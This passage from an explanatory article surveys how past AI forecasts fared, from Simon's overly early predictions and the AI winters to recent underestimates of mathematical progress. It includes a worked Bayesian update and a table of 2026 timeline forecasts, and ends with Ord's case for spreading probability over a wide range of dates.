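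He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If AI improves steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but people who see the first rise tend to expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%. Hanson's survey of progress by subfield has the same problem.

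Superforecasters probably did badly because they tend to assume that next year will look like this one. That is often the best guess in world politics, but it fails for a quantity that grows severalfold a year.

Todd's comparison covers only a year and a half, and three of the four measures in the table are tests of the technical work on which AI has improved fastest. The misses also aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the new training methods would get all three wrong.

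### Forecasts that were too fast

Most of the field's famous mistakes are in the other direction, predicting progress too early. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do", and more than sixty years have now passed.

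Disappointment with such promises helped cause two "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed. The first came in the 1970s, after the British government cut most of its support for AI research in response to a report by the mathematician James Lighthill. The second began in the late 1980s, when companies found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, cost too much to maintain. In both cases the early results had been real, but the methods didn't extend to harder problems. Investors drawn in by the promises withdrew their money, so the optimism itself may have delayed the field.

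Most researchers were more cautious than Simon. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Fewer than a third said 1992, almost a third said 2022 and the rest said later. AI Impacts points out that their median wait of 50 years was longer than in most later surveys. This conflicts with the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic, which comes from quoting only the optimists.

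AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions about AI, five of which had been settled by September. The only correct one was that AI would win an olympiad gold medal. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

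Three of those four concern work, and forecasts of AI's economic effects have been too early more often than forecasts of its abilities. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI did become good at reading scans, but hospitals still hire radiologists, who also talk to patients and colleagues, decide which scans to order and take legal responsibility. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output so far, as he and most other forecasters expected.

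Company leaders have an interest in sounding confident, and five settled predictions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy. Todd thinks the leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well. A delay of up to a year has little bearing on whether superintelligent AI is centuries away.

### Earlier dates or less confidence

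Even if forecasters have recently been too slow, shortening all their forecasts by the same factor doesn't correct them. In December 2024, the researchers expected to wait about 29 years for a solution to a Millennium-type problem. It took less than two, so their estimate was about 17 times too long. The 2023 survey put HLMI 24 years away. Dividing that wait by 17 gives early 2025, but HLMI still hadn't arrived a year and a half later.

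The researchers also got the order of events wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 22, and to solve something like a Millennium problem in 27. AI proved the theorems first and still can't wire a house. When Grace's group asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, more answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical" than under any other category. Since the researchers misjudged which abilities are hard for machines, they could also be wrong about the remaining ones, which might be harder than they think.

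Errors in one direction therefore justify less confidence, but they also justify earlier dates if they make a fast pace seem more likely than before. Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 was weighing three possibilities: present methods reach superintelligence by 2040, they reach it later this century, or AI can't learn good judgment where nobody can check the answers, which delays superintelligence by more than a century. Proofs can be checked, so mathematics could progress quickly or slowly under the third possibility. The probability she gives this year's results under that possibility is therefore between the probabilities she gives them under the other two.

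| View | Her belief before | Chance of this year's mathematics on that view | Her belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 30% | 50% | 67% |
| Later this century | 50% | 5% | 11% |
| More than a century | 20% | 25% | 22% |

She calculates the last column by multiplying the two columns before it in each row, then dividing each product by the sum of the three products. Her median moves from after 2040 to before 2040, but the probability she gives to a wait of more than a century hardly changes.

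If she had instead expected a long wait because she thought AI couldn't produce new ideas, she might have given this year's results in mathematics a 1% chance, and her belief in the long wait would have fallen from 20% to about 1%. The recent surprises are therefore strong evidence against that reason for expecting centuries, but almost no evidence against her original reason. They have mostly ruled out the middle view, that AI improves slowly and evenly at everything.

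Simon saw quick successes on problems with clear rules, such as proving theorems in logic, and wrongly inferred that success on other problems would follow. Today's systems do far more than his, including much work without clear rules, but nobody has yet shown that they can learn everything else in the same way.

### Broad timelines and the latest forecasts

Public forecasts from 2026 date several different events:

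| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with a 10% chance of more than a century |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 40% by 2050, 80% before 2100 |

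Some of the spread in these forecasts comes from differing definitions. AI could be transformative without being better than experts at everything, and a panel might not agree that AGI exists until years after somebody builds it. But definitions can't explain all of the spread, because if AI beat the top experts at virtually all tasks in 2027, most of the later dates would be far too late.

Summaries can make forecasts sound earlier than they are. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", which describes the early edge of a forecast, not its middle. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.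 If that continues, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Revenue, however, has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Even a careful panel's results can be hard to interpret. *Introducing LEAP* gives the average expert's chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030 as 23%. In that scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer, finds new cures for cancer by itself and does years of research in days or weeks. The slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant, gets 28%. But one reader argued that this summary misreports the experts' answers.

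Other surveys don't ask about dates. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests the pace worries them, but someone could hold that opinion whether their median forecast was 2030 or 2070.

Ord responds to this disagreement by arguing that the evidence isn't good enough to pin down the date, so people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and plan for the whole range. People who prepare only for their median date will be unready if AI comes early. They will also neglect work that takes decades to produce results, such as training a generation of researchers or building new institutions, even though it could matter a great deal if AI comes late.

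Past forecasts support him. Simon was too fast by at least a factor of three, and the researchers of 2024 were too slow by a factor of 17, though both knew the field as well as anyone. Nobody today has a forecasting record that justifies confidence in a particular decade, let alone a particular year.

A broad forecast can still be wrong, and making one still requires weighing the arguments. Ord can give a 10% chance to a wait of more than a century only if he thinks it fairly plausible that something will hold AI back that long. He also puts half of his probability on transformative AI arriving by 2038. If it hasn't arrived by then, and there is no other new evidence, his chance of a wait past the 2120s should double to 20%.
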